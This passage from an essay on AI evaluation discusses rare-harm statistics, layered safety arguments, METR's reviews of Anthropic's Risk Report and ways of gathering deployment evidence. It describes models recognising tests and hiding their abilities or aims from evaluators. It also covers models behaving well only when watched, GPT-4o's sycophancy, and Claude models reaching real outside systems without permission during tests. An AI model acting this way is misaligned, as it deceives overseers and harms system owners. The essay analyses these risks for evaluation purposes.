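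A much larger trial would solve only part of the problem. If its standard error were 2 points, the expected saving would be 19%, but the range for a new workplace would still be 9% to 30%, because workplaces would differ just as much.

Zero is a debatable starting point because it is about right for clinical endpoints, which decision aids barely change, but too pessimistic for measures such as recommended care. In the first example, starting from an average saving of 5% would give an expected saving of 14%. The formula also can't correct for a trial measuring the wrong outcome. Shrinking the approval ratings for the GPT-4o update by any amount would not have helped OpenAI detect sycophancy.

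### Rare and severe harms

Shrinking the estimated rate of a severe harm towards zero is a mistake. If an evaluator assumes that the harm almost never happens and then sees none in a short test, the reassuring conclusion comes mostly from the assumption.

It is more useful to calculate how common the harm could be without appearing in the test. If it occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. OpenAI applied this to a sample of 100,000 conversations, which has a 95% chance of containing at least one case if the true rate is 0.003%. Even that low rate would mean 15,000 cases a week if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had just one conversation a week.

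Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million. Evaluators can sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this, but only if they know which ones are risky. Old conversations may also contain nothing that would trigger a failure caused by a new ability.

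Averages are also the wrong measure for the worst harms, because a few minutes saved by each of a million people can't make up for a pandemic, and a developer can't recall weapon instructions that someone has already copied. Developers therefore try to argue that several independent things would have to go wrong before such a harm occurred. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment (aims that conflict with the developer's) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

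This kind of argument depends heavily on the layers being independent. If three independent layers each have a 10% chance of failing, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. If a single flaw defeats them all, that rises to one time in ten. A model that recognises tests could defeat the first two layers at once by concealing both its abilities and its aims. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

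Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The argument therefore depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, and will weaken as models improve.

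The review also has limits, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on another danger, AI rapidly speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

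No catastrophe has followed, but that is weak evidence for or against either assessment. A model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster would usually cause none, and so would a model with almost no chance of causing one.

### Better evidence and its price

| Practice | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Accuracy and alert rates on current cases | What people do with the output | Nobody benefits in the meantime |
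| Staged release | Common problems among real users | Rare or slow harms | Delay, and risk to the first users |
| Randomised withholding | Effects on outcomes, and true accuracy | Harms too rare for the sample | Some people go without a useful tool |
| Forecasts registered before release | Whether the developer's tests predict use | Problems nobody listed | Access to recent conversations |
| Incident reporting | Rare and unexpected failures | How often they happen | Staff time and legal exposure |

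Silent running exposed the badly set threshold in the London breast-screening services. OpenAI's simulations are the nearest equivalent for a chatbot, but they cover only the next reply, not the user's response to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents them as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests.

Agents are harder to run silently, because a model that can edit files or send messages could do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the responses of an agent's tools. A third model, given a real session and a simulated one, picked the simulated session as the real one in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the matching code and other records.

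A slower staged release might have limited the harm from the GPT-4o update. The problem became clear within about two days of the full launch, when everyone had the update. A first stage of one per cent of users would have reached about five million people, probably enough to produce the same complaints. But developers gain little from a slow release unless they look for problems that their earlier tests did not cover.

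Randomly withholding AI from some people gives the best evidence of its benefits, but people who rely on it may refuse to go without it, as METR's programmers did. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the comparison group the previous model, as METR did in its later pilot. They can then also test whether the new model helps people more than the previous one, which they need to know at each release.

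Registered forecasts seem to offer the most benefit for the effort, since a developer that already tests its models has most of what it needs. It could give an outside body the forecasts, the method and the rate of misbehaviour at which it would withdraw the model, so that it could not adjust them later. A series of such forecasts would also provide the missing register of successes and failures. Forecasts would not help with kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of, so developers would still need incident reports.

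Incident reporting can uncover harm caused by testing itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems without permission. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. The incidents were extremely rare; Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

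### Why waiting for deployment data is not enough

Deployment data can mislead as well. In the OpenAI study, rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions and other adjustments may partly explain this. A simple comparison of two releases could therefore lead evaluators to credit or blame the new model for a change it didn't cause.

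The records are also incomplete, because OpenAI's figures exclude business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't share their data. Its checks for deception often depend on the model's written reasoning being honest, and future models may reveal less in that reasoning. A model that behaved well only when someone was likely to look could pass these checks in deployment too.

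Even accurate data can arrive too late. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. It found a fourth in August 2026, seven months after the incident happened, in transcripts the first search had missed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, the company also disclosed a gap in its automated safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The GPT-4o problem came to light in days because users could see it in ordinary conversations.

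Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm first. The right balance depends on whether the harm can be undone. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, so releasing an update carefully and watching the results is a reasonable way to find faults of that kind. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, developers need the evidence before release, even though it will be weaker than anyone would like. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.
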